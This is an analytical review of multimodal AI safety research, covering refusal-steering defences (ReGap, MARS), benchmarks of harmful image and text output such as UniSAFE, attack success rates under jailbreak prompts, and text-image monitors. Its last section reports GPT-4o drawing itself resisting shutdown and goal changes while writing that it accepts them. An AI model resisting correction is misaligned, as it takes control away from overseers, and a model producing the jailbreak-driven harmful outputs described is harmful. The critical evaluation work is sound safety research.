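
| Model | Omni-SafetyBench, all forms | Images only | Audio only | MM-SafetyBench | OmniBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 65.7% → 20.8% | 82.1% → 17.1% | 56.6% → 8.9% | 76.8% → 14.2% | 32.4% → 34.8% |
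| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.1% → 27.8% | 86.4% → 30.6% | 57.6% → 14.2% | 69.8% → 65.4% | 47.8% → 49.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 54.5% → 27.5% | 83.8% → 48.5% | 20.8% → 8.8% | 58.1% → 36.3% | 48.8% → 49.6% |

Omni-SafetyBench counts only answers that show the model understood the request, so a model can't look safe just because it reads images poorly. MM-SafetyBench counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the model misread the picture and said something harmless.

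ReGap did little for MiniCPM-o-4.5 on MM-SafetyBench, although it worked well on the images in Omni-SafetyBench. Its drift estimate and threshold came from other Omni-SafetyBench requests, so the correction may have suited that benchmark's style better.

Some of MiniCPM-o-4.5's other results are hard to reconcile with the published settings. For audio with text, the stronger correction is set to 0.00, which would leave the activations unchanged. The method assigned this correction to 99% of harmful inputs of that type, yet their attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 16.6%.

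The team didn't report how often ReGap makes a model refuse harmless requests. Accuracy on ordinary tests barely changed, which rules out widespread refusals on those questions. ReGap also applied the weaker correction to 97% to 100% of harmless inputs, depending on the model and the form of input. But these inputs were ordinary instructions, and a question about storing medicines safely, asked with a photo of pills, would be a harder test.

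### MARS: strengthening the text direction

The Trento team's method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), pushes a model's activations along the refusal direction. The team first tried this without correcting for the input's modality. When steered at most layers, the models refused more unsafe pictures than safe ones, so the direction learned from text carried useful information about images. But when steered at one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe pictures.

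The cause was the lean towards refusal that safe and unsafe pictures share. To estimate it, the team averaged the activations for randomly coloured images, which contain nothing harmful or even recognizable. MARS subtracts this average, μ, from each new activation:

h_c = h − μ

The team used 128 coloured images for this re-centring step, but eight gave similar results. Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures without re-centring and 7.3% with it.

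If the re-centred activation has a negative projection onto the refusal direction, MARS leaves the model alone. If the projection is positive, it pushes the activation towards refusal:

h′ = h + d × r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The distance d runs from the re-centred activation to the closer of two centres, the average for accepted text and the average for refused text. This limit should keep the activation in a region the model has encountered with text. The published formula multiplies by the projection and then divides by its size, which gives the same result. The projection therefore determines whether there is a push but does not directly set its size. A picture barely on the refusal side can get as large a push as a clearly harmful one.

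MARS uses only text examples to choose which layer to change. The table shows its effect on five models. The picture columns show how the models responded when asked to caption images from ViSU, which has 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. MMMU-Pro tests general understanding of pictures, and VideoSafetyBench pairs unsafe videos with harmless-looking questions.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy | Unsafe videos refused |
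|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 26.5% → 26.6% | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 34.8% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 36.5% → 36.5% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 35.6% → 24.5% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

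Except on InternVL 3.5, the gains on video are impressive for a direction that came entirely from text. The tests did not include audio, so the evidence does not fully support the "modality-agnostic" in the name.

The rate of wrong refusals matters most when unsafe pictures are rare. Suppose people ask InternVL 3.5 to caption 1,000 pictures, of which 10 are unsafe. With MARS it would refuse about 7 of the unsafe ones and 102 of the 990 safe ones:

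10 × 0.704 ≈ 7 and 990 × 0.103 ≈ 102

For Qwen3-VL the figures would be about 8 and 22. Many users would find even that annoying, and refusing to describe an unsafe picture isn't always right, since a moderator or a blind user may have a good reason to ask what it shows.

Qwen3.5 refused very few safe pictures but lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro and 12.6 points on an easier version of the test. The Trento team describes the model's extra refusals as modest, but the loss of accuracy is substantial. A low refusal rate on captions evidently doesn't guarantee that the model still works well on other harmless tasks.

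### An audit across architectures

ReGap and MARS each did well in their own developers' tests. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, July 2026) compared several related defences under the same conditions. It included neither ReGap nor MARS, so it is evidence about the general approach.

Yin and colleagues used five vision-language models: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. They tested each at an early, a middle and a late layer, which gave 15 settings. Four of the five candidates subtract a vector of the same size from the activations, so that only the direction differs:

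- the average shift that a harmless image causes
- the extra shift that harmful images cause, based on ShiftDC
- a refusal direction from text, based on a method called CMRM
- a random direction, as a control.

The fifth candidate is a written instruction to ignore the image. The table's last column counts the settings in which no other candidate both increased refusals more and reduced accuracy less.

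| Candidate | Average gain in refusals | Average loss of accuracy | Settings where nothing beat it on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average image shift | 21.9 points | 0.1 points | 7 of 15 |
| Extra shift from harmful images | 25.9 points | 0.6 points | 7 of 15 |
| Refusal direction from text | 17.1 points | 0.1 points | 2 of 15 |
| Random direction | −1.0 points | 0.7 points | 2 of 15 |
| "Ignore the image" | 26.7 points | 1.4 points | 9 of 15 |

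Random changes of the same size did not affect refusals, which is strong evidence that the direction of the change matters. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, subtracting the average image shift at the middle layer raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9%, while an equally large random change left them at 15.9%. Subtracting the image shift raised refusals significantly more than the random change did in 13 of the 15 settings, or 11 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The effect of subtracting the shift grew from the early to the late layer in every model, which fits the earlier finding that refusal begins at particular depths.

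No candidate worked best on every model. The instruction to ignore the image worked best on Qwen2.5-VL but barely changed refusals on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The average image shift worked best on Pixtral, and the extra shift from harmful images worked best on Qwen2-VL-2B. The average image shift from LLaVA-1.5-13B was also useless on Pixtral, and vice versa. This is unsurprising because the same coordinates need not mean the same thing in separately trained networks. A developer therefore has to calculate a direction for each model.

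The side effects remain uncertain because Yin and colleagues tested accuracy on 98 multiple-choice questions per setting and didn't measure wrongly refused requests. With a margin of about 2 points, most of the accuracy losses in the table are too small to tell apart.

A more serious problem is that the audit and the Trento team both counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". When Yin and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, the average gain from removing the image shift fell from 41 points to 8. (These averages come from the separate test, where the gains were larger than in the table.) The judge also counted polite deflections as refusals, and by that standard the models were already refusing 81% to 95% of the requests. The image shift still beat the random direction in 13 settings.

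The same thing happened with MARS in one of the Trento team's tests, which paired harmful pictures with neutrally worded requests. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 62.0% to 98.3%, but the share of its answers that a safety classifier judged safe rose only from 92.0% to 99.6%. On Gemma 3, that share rose from 37.4% to 82.1%. MARS can therefore make a model much safer, but on some models part of the rise in refusals comes from replacing answers that were already safe.

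In the audit, the text-derived refusal direction also overlapped with the average image shift in all 15 settings, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.35. At that value, about 12% of the shift's squared length (0.35²) lies along the text direction. The rest is perpendicular to it and could include the drift that ReGap removes. Yin and colleagues interpret the overlap as a shared movement from refusal to compliance. However, the sign of a cosine depends on which group average the researchers subtracted from the other, so the sign alone doesn't show whether an image raises or lowers the projection onto the refusal direction. The answer may differ between models.

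### A bound from how similar speech and text are

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Alignment Curse* that if a model's activations for speech and text are similar enough, its rates of unsafe output must be similar too. Their argument doesn't require identifying a refusal direction.

Take a set of requests in both typed and spoken form. Let z be the model's internal state partway through the network, and let P_text and P_audio be the distributions of z for the two forms. Chen and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

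KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = average of log [P_audio(z) / P_text(z)], with z drawn from P_audio

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If it is at most δ, then

|unsafe rate for audio − unsafe rate for text| ≤ √(δ/2)

The proof has two steps.

1. Let f(z) be the probability of an unsafe answer from state z. The rest of the network is the same for both forms of input, so f is also the same, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The average of such a function can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states.
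2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2).

For δ = 0.02, the limit is √0.01 = 0.10, so the two rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. With this δ, someone shown a state from an equal mix of typed and spoken requests could correctly guess which kind it was at most 55% of the time. For δ = 2, the limit is √1 = 1, which gives no information because two rates can never differ by more than 100 percentage points.

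Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence in the final layer of two models, using three sets of harmful prompts that other researchers developed to get around refusals. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how specifically and convincingly an answer complies. The bound applies to the average harm score as well as to rates.

| Model | Prompts | Estimated KL | Largest possible gap | Harm score, text | Harm score, speech |
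|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | C | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| InteractiveOmni | A | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni | B | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni | C | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 |

All the gaps are within their bounds. But on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, collections B and C had nearly the same gap despite very different divergences. The bound is a guarantee when the divergence is small, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap when the divergence is large.

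### What the bound assumes

The typed and spoken requests must have the same meaning. Chen and colleagues made the recordings with text-to-speech software, and suggest that reading the requests aloud removed the unusual formatting in collection C.

The form of the input must also affect the answer only through z. A language model can use its activations for every earlier token as it writes, so z has to include everything the rest of the network uses. An estimate based on only part of z does not strictly support the guarantee.

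The true divergence is also unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to tell text activations from audio ones. If the classifier misses real differences, the estimate can be too low and the limit too strict. But the divergence includes every difference, even those unrelated to safety. A model's activations might differ clearly between spoken and written requests while the model refuses both in exactly the same way.

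The result is also only an average over one set of requests, so the model could have the same unsafe rate on two forms while failing on different requests in each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for changes to the audio that disrupt its alignment with text.

Nothing in the proof is specific to audio, so the bound also applies to images. Chen and colleagues did not estimate the divergence for images, but the large drift that the Harbin team found suggests that the bound would often be uninformative there.

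### Weaknesses carry over as well

With δ = 0.02, a model that gives unsafe answers to 5% of typed requests will do so for at most 15% of the same requests when spoken. But prompts that elicit unsafe answers 80% of the time in text will do so at least 70% of the time in speech. Closer alignment between text and speech carries over a model's weaknesses along with its safety, which Chen and colleagues call the alignment curse. If software transcribes speech perfectly before a text model answers, the divergence is 0 and both carry over completely.

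In InteractiveOmni, by contrast, speech and text activations were far apart, and the three collections worked much less well when spoken. This gap may have protected the model, although it may also have understood the spoken prompts less well. On plain harmful requests, its average harm score was low in both forms, 0.07 for text and 0.09 for speech.

This limits text-guided alignment and ReGap, which make other inputs resemble text. Even if either worked perfectly, a picture would only be about as safe as the same request in writing, and a developer would still have to fix the text training for any requests the model wrongly answers in writing. MARS can go beyond the text model's own refusals because it pushes activations towards refusal as well as re-centring them. On LLaVA-1.5, which refused only 33% of the harmful written requests used to find the direction, MARS raised refusals of unsafe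 pictures by 28 points.

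## UniSAFE: comparing harmful output in text and in images

A model that refuses to write something harmful may still draw it. *UniSAFE*, a benchmark from a team mainly at KAIST in South Korea, tests this by varying the form of both the request and the answer. GPT-5 produced a harmful result for 26.4% of written requests for images and 6.2% of written requests for text. The team concludes that models in general are less safe when they produce images. Its evidence is strong for GPT-5 but mixed for other models, and on a second benchmark, several open models were less safe when they produced text.

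### From one target to several tasks

*UniSAFE* covers seven combinations of input and output, four with image output and three with text output. For each type of harm, the KAIST team collected 20 short harmful elements. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded these into target descriptions and turned each target into several tasks. Two human reviewers checked every set of tasks, and a third settled disagreements.

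One fairly mild target is a school bully pushing a smaller student's head into a toilet. It became four tasks.

| Task | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Text-to-image | A written description of the whole scene |
| Image editing | A picture of the students and an instruction to change the bully's pose |
| Image composition | Two pictures and an instruction to copy an action from one to the other |
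| Multi-turn editing | Four instructions in a row, the first for an ordinary scene in a school bathroom |

Only the text-to-image task states the harm openly. The team designed the parts of the other three to look harmless separately.

UniSAFE turns each harmful text output it targets into three tasks, which differ in the form of the input. For a scam email that imitates Amazon, the model receives the request as typed text, as an image of the same words, or as an image of a rough draft with a typed instruction to finish it.

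There are 781 picture targets and 1,226 text targets:

781 × 4 + 1,226 × 3 = 6,802 scenarios

An appendix lists 862 picture targets, which would make 7,126 scenarios, so one of the two counts must be wrong.

### Attack success in pictures and text

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each classify every output as harmful or not and give it a risk rating. The rating is 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless output, and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. The attack success rate is the average of the three models' yes-or-no decisions, weighted so that each broad category of harm counts equally.

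The table shows attack success rates for eight of the 15 models. A dash means that the model's official release doesn't support the task.

| Model | Text-to-image | Image editing | Image composition | Multi-turn editing | Text-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | – | – | – | 50.3% |
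| Show-o | 60.6% | – | – | – | 15.5% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | – | – | – | 54.1% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 43.1% |

Eleven of the 12 models that did both text-to-image and text-to-text tasks had a higher rate of harmful output for images than for text. The exception was Nexus-GEN, whose rate was half a percentage point higher for text.

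The four image tasks share the same targets, so comparisons among them are well controlled. GPT-5 did worst on image composition and Gemini did worst on multi-turn editing, which suggests that their safeguards work less well when the harm is spread over several images or instructions.

Some figures in UniSAFE's prose don't match its tables. The prose puts GPT-5's attack success rate on text output below 5%, but the table gives 6.2% for typed requests, 5.5% for requests printed in a picture and 12.7% for requests split between the two. The prose also puts GPT-5's average for the picture tasks at 32.97%, although the four figures above average 30.4%. Gemini's average for text tasks is 32.97%, so the GPT-5 figure may be a copying error.

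### Refusing to write and refusing to draw

The KAIST team counted a refusal as system-level if the service returned an error or nothing, and as model-level if the answer began with words such as "sorry" or "I cannot". GPT-5 refused more often than Gemini on every task. On tasks with text output, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level, while most of Gemini's were system-level. On tasks with image output, both refused only at system level.

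The UniSAFE team suspects that the companies run extra filters around image generation, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. If so, the refusals a model learned from text do little to stop harmful pictures. But the language model might also decline to pass a request to the image generator, and the user might see only an error message, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

The published risk ratings allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-5 refused. Because a refusal scores 0 and a harmless output 1,

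average rating = 1 − share refused + attack success rate + share rated 3

On text-to-text tasks, GPT-5's average rating was 0.47 and its attack success rate was 0.062. The share of responses rated 3 is therefore between 0 and 0.062, which means GPT-5 refused between 59% and 65% of the requests. On text-to-image tasks, its average rating was 0.78, and the same calculation gives a refusal rate between 48% and 75%. GPT-5 may therefore have refused image requests about as often as text requests.

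Text and images differed more clearly when the model didn't refuse. Between 15% and 18% of the written answers it then gave were harmful, compared with at least half of the pictures. A written answer can leave out the dangerous part or give only general advice, while a picture of the requested scene usually shows what the user asked for.

Open models give more direct evidence that refusals don't carry over to image generation. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 harmful requests. Janus-Pro refused 39.8% of the harmful text requests and Show-o2 refused 51.9%, but the open models never refused a request for an image. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the way these models generate images, which makes refusing difficult. Janus-Pro, for example, produces exactly 576 image tokens for each picture, so it can't write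 a refusal instead.

### What the human raters saw

To check the judges, the KAIST team had three people rate up to 3,540 outputs from GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen. The correlation between the people's ratings and the judges' was 0.962, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That figure is based on only 20 pairs of averages, one for each combination of model and task. GPT-5 had low ratings on almost everything and Qwen had high ones, so the people and the judges could produce a high correlation just by agreeing on which model is riskier. They could still disagree about whether a given model is riskier in images or in text, and for Gemini they did. The table shows average risk ratings, where higher means riskier.

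| Model | People, text-to-image | People, text-to-text | Judges, text-to-image | Judges, text-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.42 | 1.69 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Qwen | 2.14 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 1.72 |

People rated Gemini's text as riskier than its pictures, while the judges rated the two about the same. Averaged over all the tasks, people's ratings for pictures and text were far apart only for GPT-5, at 1.10 and 0.76. They were 1.65 and 1.56 for Gemini, and 1.98 each for Qwen.

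Gemini's attack success rates also depend on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the rates were 45.4% for text-to-image requests and 22.6% for text-to-text requests. They were 37.7% and 34.3% with the Qwen judge, and 48.9% and 52.3% with GPT-5 Nano, which reverses the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was judging text it had written, but it was also the most lenient judge of every other model's text, so its low text-to-text rate may not be due to a bias toward its own output. For GPT-5, the gap was between 16 and 25 points with every judge.

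### Different requests, harms and models

*UniSAFE* does not use any target for both a picture task and a text task, so comparing text-to-image with text-to-text also means comparing different requests. The requests also differ in style: the picture requests describe the harmful scene openly, while the text requests are supposed to hide the harm inside an innocent task such as translating or summarizing. The scam example is an exception, because it asks outright for a "fraudulent" email.

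This could favour either set. An open description is easier for a filter to catch, which would make pictures look safer. But if nothing stops the request, an open description leads directly to the harmful result, while a disguised one may have a harmless answer.

Some of the picture targets are also debatable. One shows a make-up artist on a film set finishing a fake bullet wound, which the benchmark classifies as graphic violence. Many people would see nothing wrong with this request, and a model that fulfils it hasn't necessarily failed.

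The categories of harm differ as well. Pictures and text share six, including violence and hate. The seventh category for pictures covers trademarks and the use of real people's likenesses, while text has three more, for cybersecurity, privacy and scams. Because all categories count equally, one unusual category can shift the result. Suppose a model's attack success rate is 20% in each of the six shared categories and 80% in the seventh category for pictures. Its overall rate for pictures would be

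(6 × 20% + 80%) ÷ 7 ≈ 28.6%

This would appear as a gap of almost nine points in the scores even if the model were equally safe in text and images on every harm they share. Recalculating the scores with only the shared categories would remove this problem.

The Gemini comparison uses two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images. The team accessed GPT-5 through a single interface and doesn't say which model generated its images. The commercial results therefore apply to products and can't show whether safety training affects a single network's text and images differently.

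A fairer test would request the same harmful content as text and as an image. For example, a tester could ask for a completed prescription with a real doctor's name on it, and change only the requested format between the two prompts.

### A second benchmark with a different result

Peng and colleagues also tested both text and image outputs. They counted an output as safe only if it was harmless both by itself and given what the user wanted. The table shows the share of safe outputs for seven open models.

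| Model | Safe text | Safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | 16.2% | 76.2% |
| Emu3 | 17.3% | 70.8% |
| BAGEL | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| Harmon | 79.7% | 72.3% |
| Tar-1.5B | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| Show-o2 | 89.4% | 65.9% |

Four of the seven models were less safe in text than in images, though the difference was small for Janus-Pro. UniSAFE also uses different requests for text and images, so it can't show which form is less safe. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that this depends on the model and the requests.

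The models in the table range from 16% to 89% in text but only from 64% to 76% in images. The three models that were safest in text were slightly less safe in images than the two that were least safe in text. Show-o2 was much safer than Emu3 in text, but whatever caused that difference apparently did not make its images safer.

### Why a weak model can look safe

Poor drawing can make a model look safe, just as poor reading of images can. A model that accepts every request but can carry out only a fifth of them has an attack success rate of 20%. A model that refuses half and carries out 90% of the rest has a rate of 45%, even though its safeguards are much better.

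OmniGen2's attack success rate was 55.8% when the request described the whole scene, 26.1% when the model had to combine two pictures, and 17.4% when it had to make a series of edits. The targets were the same, and the KAIST team found no sign of refusals in any of the open models. OmniGen2's rate most likely fell because it failed to follow the harder instructions. The team gives the same explanation for the open models' low rates on these tasks.

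Results from the three open models that attempted all seven tasks weaken the claim that picture tasks are "consistently more vulnerable". All three had lower average rates of harmful output for pictures than for text: 33% versus 43% for Nexus-GEN, 36% versus 37% for OmniGen2, and 42% versus 47% for UniWorld-V1. If the averages exclude the tasks that these models do badly, however, pictures look riskier than text for OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1.

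*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) argues that safety tests of image generators should separate safety failures from failures to generate the picture. One way to do this would be to give each model harmless versions of the same tasks, such as combining a photo of a kitchen with a photo of a teapot, then compare safety only on the kinds of task it can do.

The KAIST team also reports that more capable models are riskier, with a correlation of 0.53 between drawing skill and attack success on pictures. That correlation was calculated from four models, and with so few, unrelated numbers would produce one at least that strong about 47% of the time. Using each model's average attack success rate for pictures, as listed in the team's table, gives a correlation of −0.28.

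*FVH-Bench* (October 2026) provides better evidence. This benchmark uses 669 prompts to examine both what a picture shows and what it could help someone do. For instance, a fake receipt shows nothing shocking but could be used for fraud. Stronger image generators tended to produce more of this kind of harm.

Neither work compares images with text, so the size of the gap in newer commercial systems is still uncertain. Even *UniSAFE* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, although Google had already announced Gemini 3 Pro Image.

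### Show-o and Show-o2

Show-o had one of the largest gaps in *UniSAFE*, with an attack success rate 45 percentage points higher for images than for text. Its successor, Show-o2, had a much smaller gap because its text output was far more harmful than Show-o's.

| Task | Show-o | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| Text-to-text | 15.5% | 54.1% |
| Request printed in a picture | 0.0% | 13.2% |
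| Request split between picture and text | 5.3% | 39.9% |

More frequent refusals don't explain why the original Show-o was safer. When requests were printed in a picture, its average risk rating was exactly 1.00, so every output was harmless and none was a refusal. It probably couldn't read or follow the printed instructions. On text-to-text, its average was 1.19, so it refused at most 12% of the requests. Its low rates for text probably reflect weak writing more than good safety training.

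Show-o's text backbone started from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model, and Show-o2's from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is larger and more capable. The KAIST team suggests that some of the risk came from the new backbone, because Qwen2.5 had the highest risk in the benchmark. The published table doesn't support that reason. It lists Qwen2.5-VL, a version that also processes images, and shows higher text-to-text rates for four other models.

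Peng and colleagues tested the backbone itself, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of their harmful text requests. The rate was higher for three unified models built on it, at 9.7% for Show-o2, 25.7% for Tar-7B and 46.3% for BAGEL. So on these requests, the backbone started out safe and lost some of its safety when developers trained it to handle images as well.

Peng and colleagues gave the models 630 harmful text prompts and measured the total probability that each model assigned, at the start of its answer, to words that typically begin a refusal. The total was 94.2% for the original Qwen model, 17.3% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for BAGEL. The list of words may be too broad, because the researchers' judge classified only 27.3% of the Qwen model's answers as explicit refusals. But the drop is so steep that BAGEL has clearly lost much of the tendency to refuse, even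 when no picture is involved.

Show-o2 gave unsafe answers to 54.1% of the text requests in *UniSAFE* but only 9.7% of those in the other benchmark. The disguised wording in *UniSAFE* may explain much of the difference. If so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might fail on those requests too, and the KAIST team would be partly right about the backbone. Running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 1,226 text requests would show how much of the risk was already present in that model.

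The new backbone seems to have had little effect on image safety. Show-o2's attack success rate rose by only five points for images, compared with 39 points for text. Even that small rise may have another cause, since its developers also changed how the model generates images. Choosing a safer text backbone might therefore make a model's text safer but not its images.

### Harm spread across words and pictures

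Unified models can also answer with text and a picture together, and the combination can do more harm than either part. For example, a short article might claim that a town's water is poisonous and include a realistic picture of brown water coming out of a kitchen tap. Many readers would doubt the article without the picture, which is harmless on its own. *Wan-Weaver* (2026), which describes a model that mixes text and images in one answer, warns that closely matched words and pictures can make misinformation more believable.

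*UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and BAGEL on 495 requests of this kind, and all five produced harmful combinations. However, the researchers chose most of the requests because a language model had judged that adding a picture would increase the harm, and they scored only the combined answers. The results show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is or how much the picture adds.

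Separate text and image monitors could each approve their half of such an answer. To judge the whole answer, a monitor would need to see the words and the picture together, and preferably the user's request as well. Peng and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 229 edited pictures. The two agreed on 93.0% of the pictures when they knew what the user wanted, but on 79.9% when they saw only the picture. Some edits were so slight that people weren't sure what they were looking at.

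Asking a model to check its own outputs may not help much. When the KAIST team asked models whether their own outputs were harmful, most models agreed with the outside judges only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

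## What GPT-4o wrote and what it drew about itself

The *UniSAFE* benchmark used different requests for its text and picture tasks, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the output's form. *Show, not tell*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by Daniel Tan and a co-author who goes by eggsyntax, came closer, although its subject was the model itself rather than disallowed content. Tan and eggsyntax asked GPT-4o the same questions about shutdown, changes to its goals and similar matters, once for a written answer and once for a picture. GPT-4o rarely wrote that it would resist changes to its goals, but it often drew itself resisting.

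GPT-4o appeared to accept correction in its written answers and to resist it in its pictures. This contrast is evidence that the model described itself inconsistently across text and images, but it doesn't show which description was accurate, if either was. The contrast also depends on what counts as resistance in a picture, since a robot with folded arms could be defiant or just waiting.

### Four explanations

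Developers train chatbots on written examples to describe themselves in a calm, cooperative way. That training may not have carried over to GPT-4o's pictures. The comic format could also explain the conflict, since a strip about a robot that willingly accepts new goals would have little plot. Or a chat model may have added the conflict in words when it rewrote the request for the image generator. The picture may also show a fictional AI character rather than the model that drew it.

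These explanations can overlap, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text training did not reach pictures | Plain diagrams show resistance, but comic scripts in words do not | Written scripts show as much resistance as drawn comics |
| Comics call for conflict | Written scripts show resistance, but plain diagrams do not | Diagrams show as much resistance as comics |
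| Rewriting added the conflict | The rewritten prompt mentions resistance | Pictures show resistance that the prompt never mentioned |
| The picture shows a character | Comics about other AI systems show as much resistance | Only comics about GPT-4o show it |

### Comics and conflict

JustisMills makes the case for comic conventions in *AI Self Portraits Aren't Accurate*, an essay posted on LessWrong the same month. ChatGPT's comics about its own experience tended to be full of chains and existential horror. JustisMills argues that the underlying model predicts what a character called ChatGPT would say, and that the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation are mostly restrictive rules, so the model predicts an ominous comic because that fits a story about an AI bound by narrow rules.

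Two details in the comics support this. In one comic, the chatbot sighs at "another jailbreak attempt", and in another it complains of "too much input constantly". These complaints suit a story about an overworked robot, but they were false of ChatGPT. Each conversation was separate at the time, so the model had no memory of other users' attempts and no input from outside the conversation it was in.

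JustisMills also told ChatGPT to remember, when drawing itself, how cool it is not to feel pain, and the comic changed. That fits the idea that ChatGPT was playing a character who responds to cues in the prompt. But it is only one example, and a person with real complaints might also draw something more cheerful if asked to think about the good side of their situation.

Asking for a comic script in words would separate the effect of the genre from the effect of drawing:

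total difference = (written script − plain answer) + (drawn comic − written script)

Each term is the share of answers that show resistance. As an invented example, suppose GPT-4o resisted in 5% of plain answers, 60% of written scripts and 75% of drawn comics. The comic format would then account for 55 points of the 70-point difference, and drawing for the other 15. If only 10% of the written scripts had shown resistance, drawing would account for 65 points, which would much more strongly support the idea that text training failed to carry over to images.

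The written script would serve the same purpose as the framed text in the Qwen-Audio experiment. A plain answer and a drawn comic differ in both genre and modality, so comparing them alone can't separate the two effects.

### Rewritten prompts

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into GPT-4o, so it is reasonable to treat a picture as the model's own output. However, according to Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, ChatGPT can alter a prompt before it reaches the image model, and is more likely to do so if the prompt lacks description. A question such as "What would you do if someone changed your goals?" contains almost no visual description, so it may be especially likely to be altered.

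Rewriting a prompt can add emotion. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the user requests a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt describes both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifies a "warm, heartwarming style", neither of which the user mentioned. Rewriting could add rebelliousness to a request for a picture of a robot in the same way.

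If that happened, the conflict began in text, between two things the chat model wrote. It would have described a resisting robot in the image prompt, even though it gave a calm written answer when asked directly. The image would then have shown what the prompt described.

Developers who use OpenAI's image tool can check this for each picture by reading the revised prompt. But the guide covers newer models such as GPT-5.5 and can't show what happened to any particular picture in April 2025. In the system it describes, a chat model revises the prompt and a separate GPT Image model draws the picture, so it is hard to say which of the two a self-portrait would depict.

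### What a model can draw but not describe

Some direct evidence shows that training or knowledge can affect one kind of output and not the other. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, describe them in writing. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements on a checklist, while the pictures failed about 6%. The model drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly, but wrote that Harry was holding a wand instead of a sword.

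The checklist somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers listed every serious invention they had found in either the images or the written descriptions, such as a character who isn't on the poster, and required each to be absent. All of those inventions came from the written descriptions, so the descriptions were bound to fail nearly all of these items. But smaller errors, like the wand, were still about five times as common in the text.

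To test this under controlled conditions, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 fictional people from their names, changing only the weights of the language backbone. The models then drew features such as eye colour and hairstyle about three times as accurately as they could name them in multiple-choice questions, where their answers were barely better than guessing. This gap is perhaps unsurprising, because the training paired names with pictures and never with descriptions, but it shows that a language backbone can store information in a way that helps the model draw but not write.

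This weakens the idea that GPT-4o must have been hiding something in its written answers, because a model can draw what it doesn't write without concealing anything. Unlike a film poster, though, what GPT-4o would do if someone changed its goals may have no correct description.

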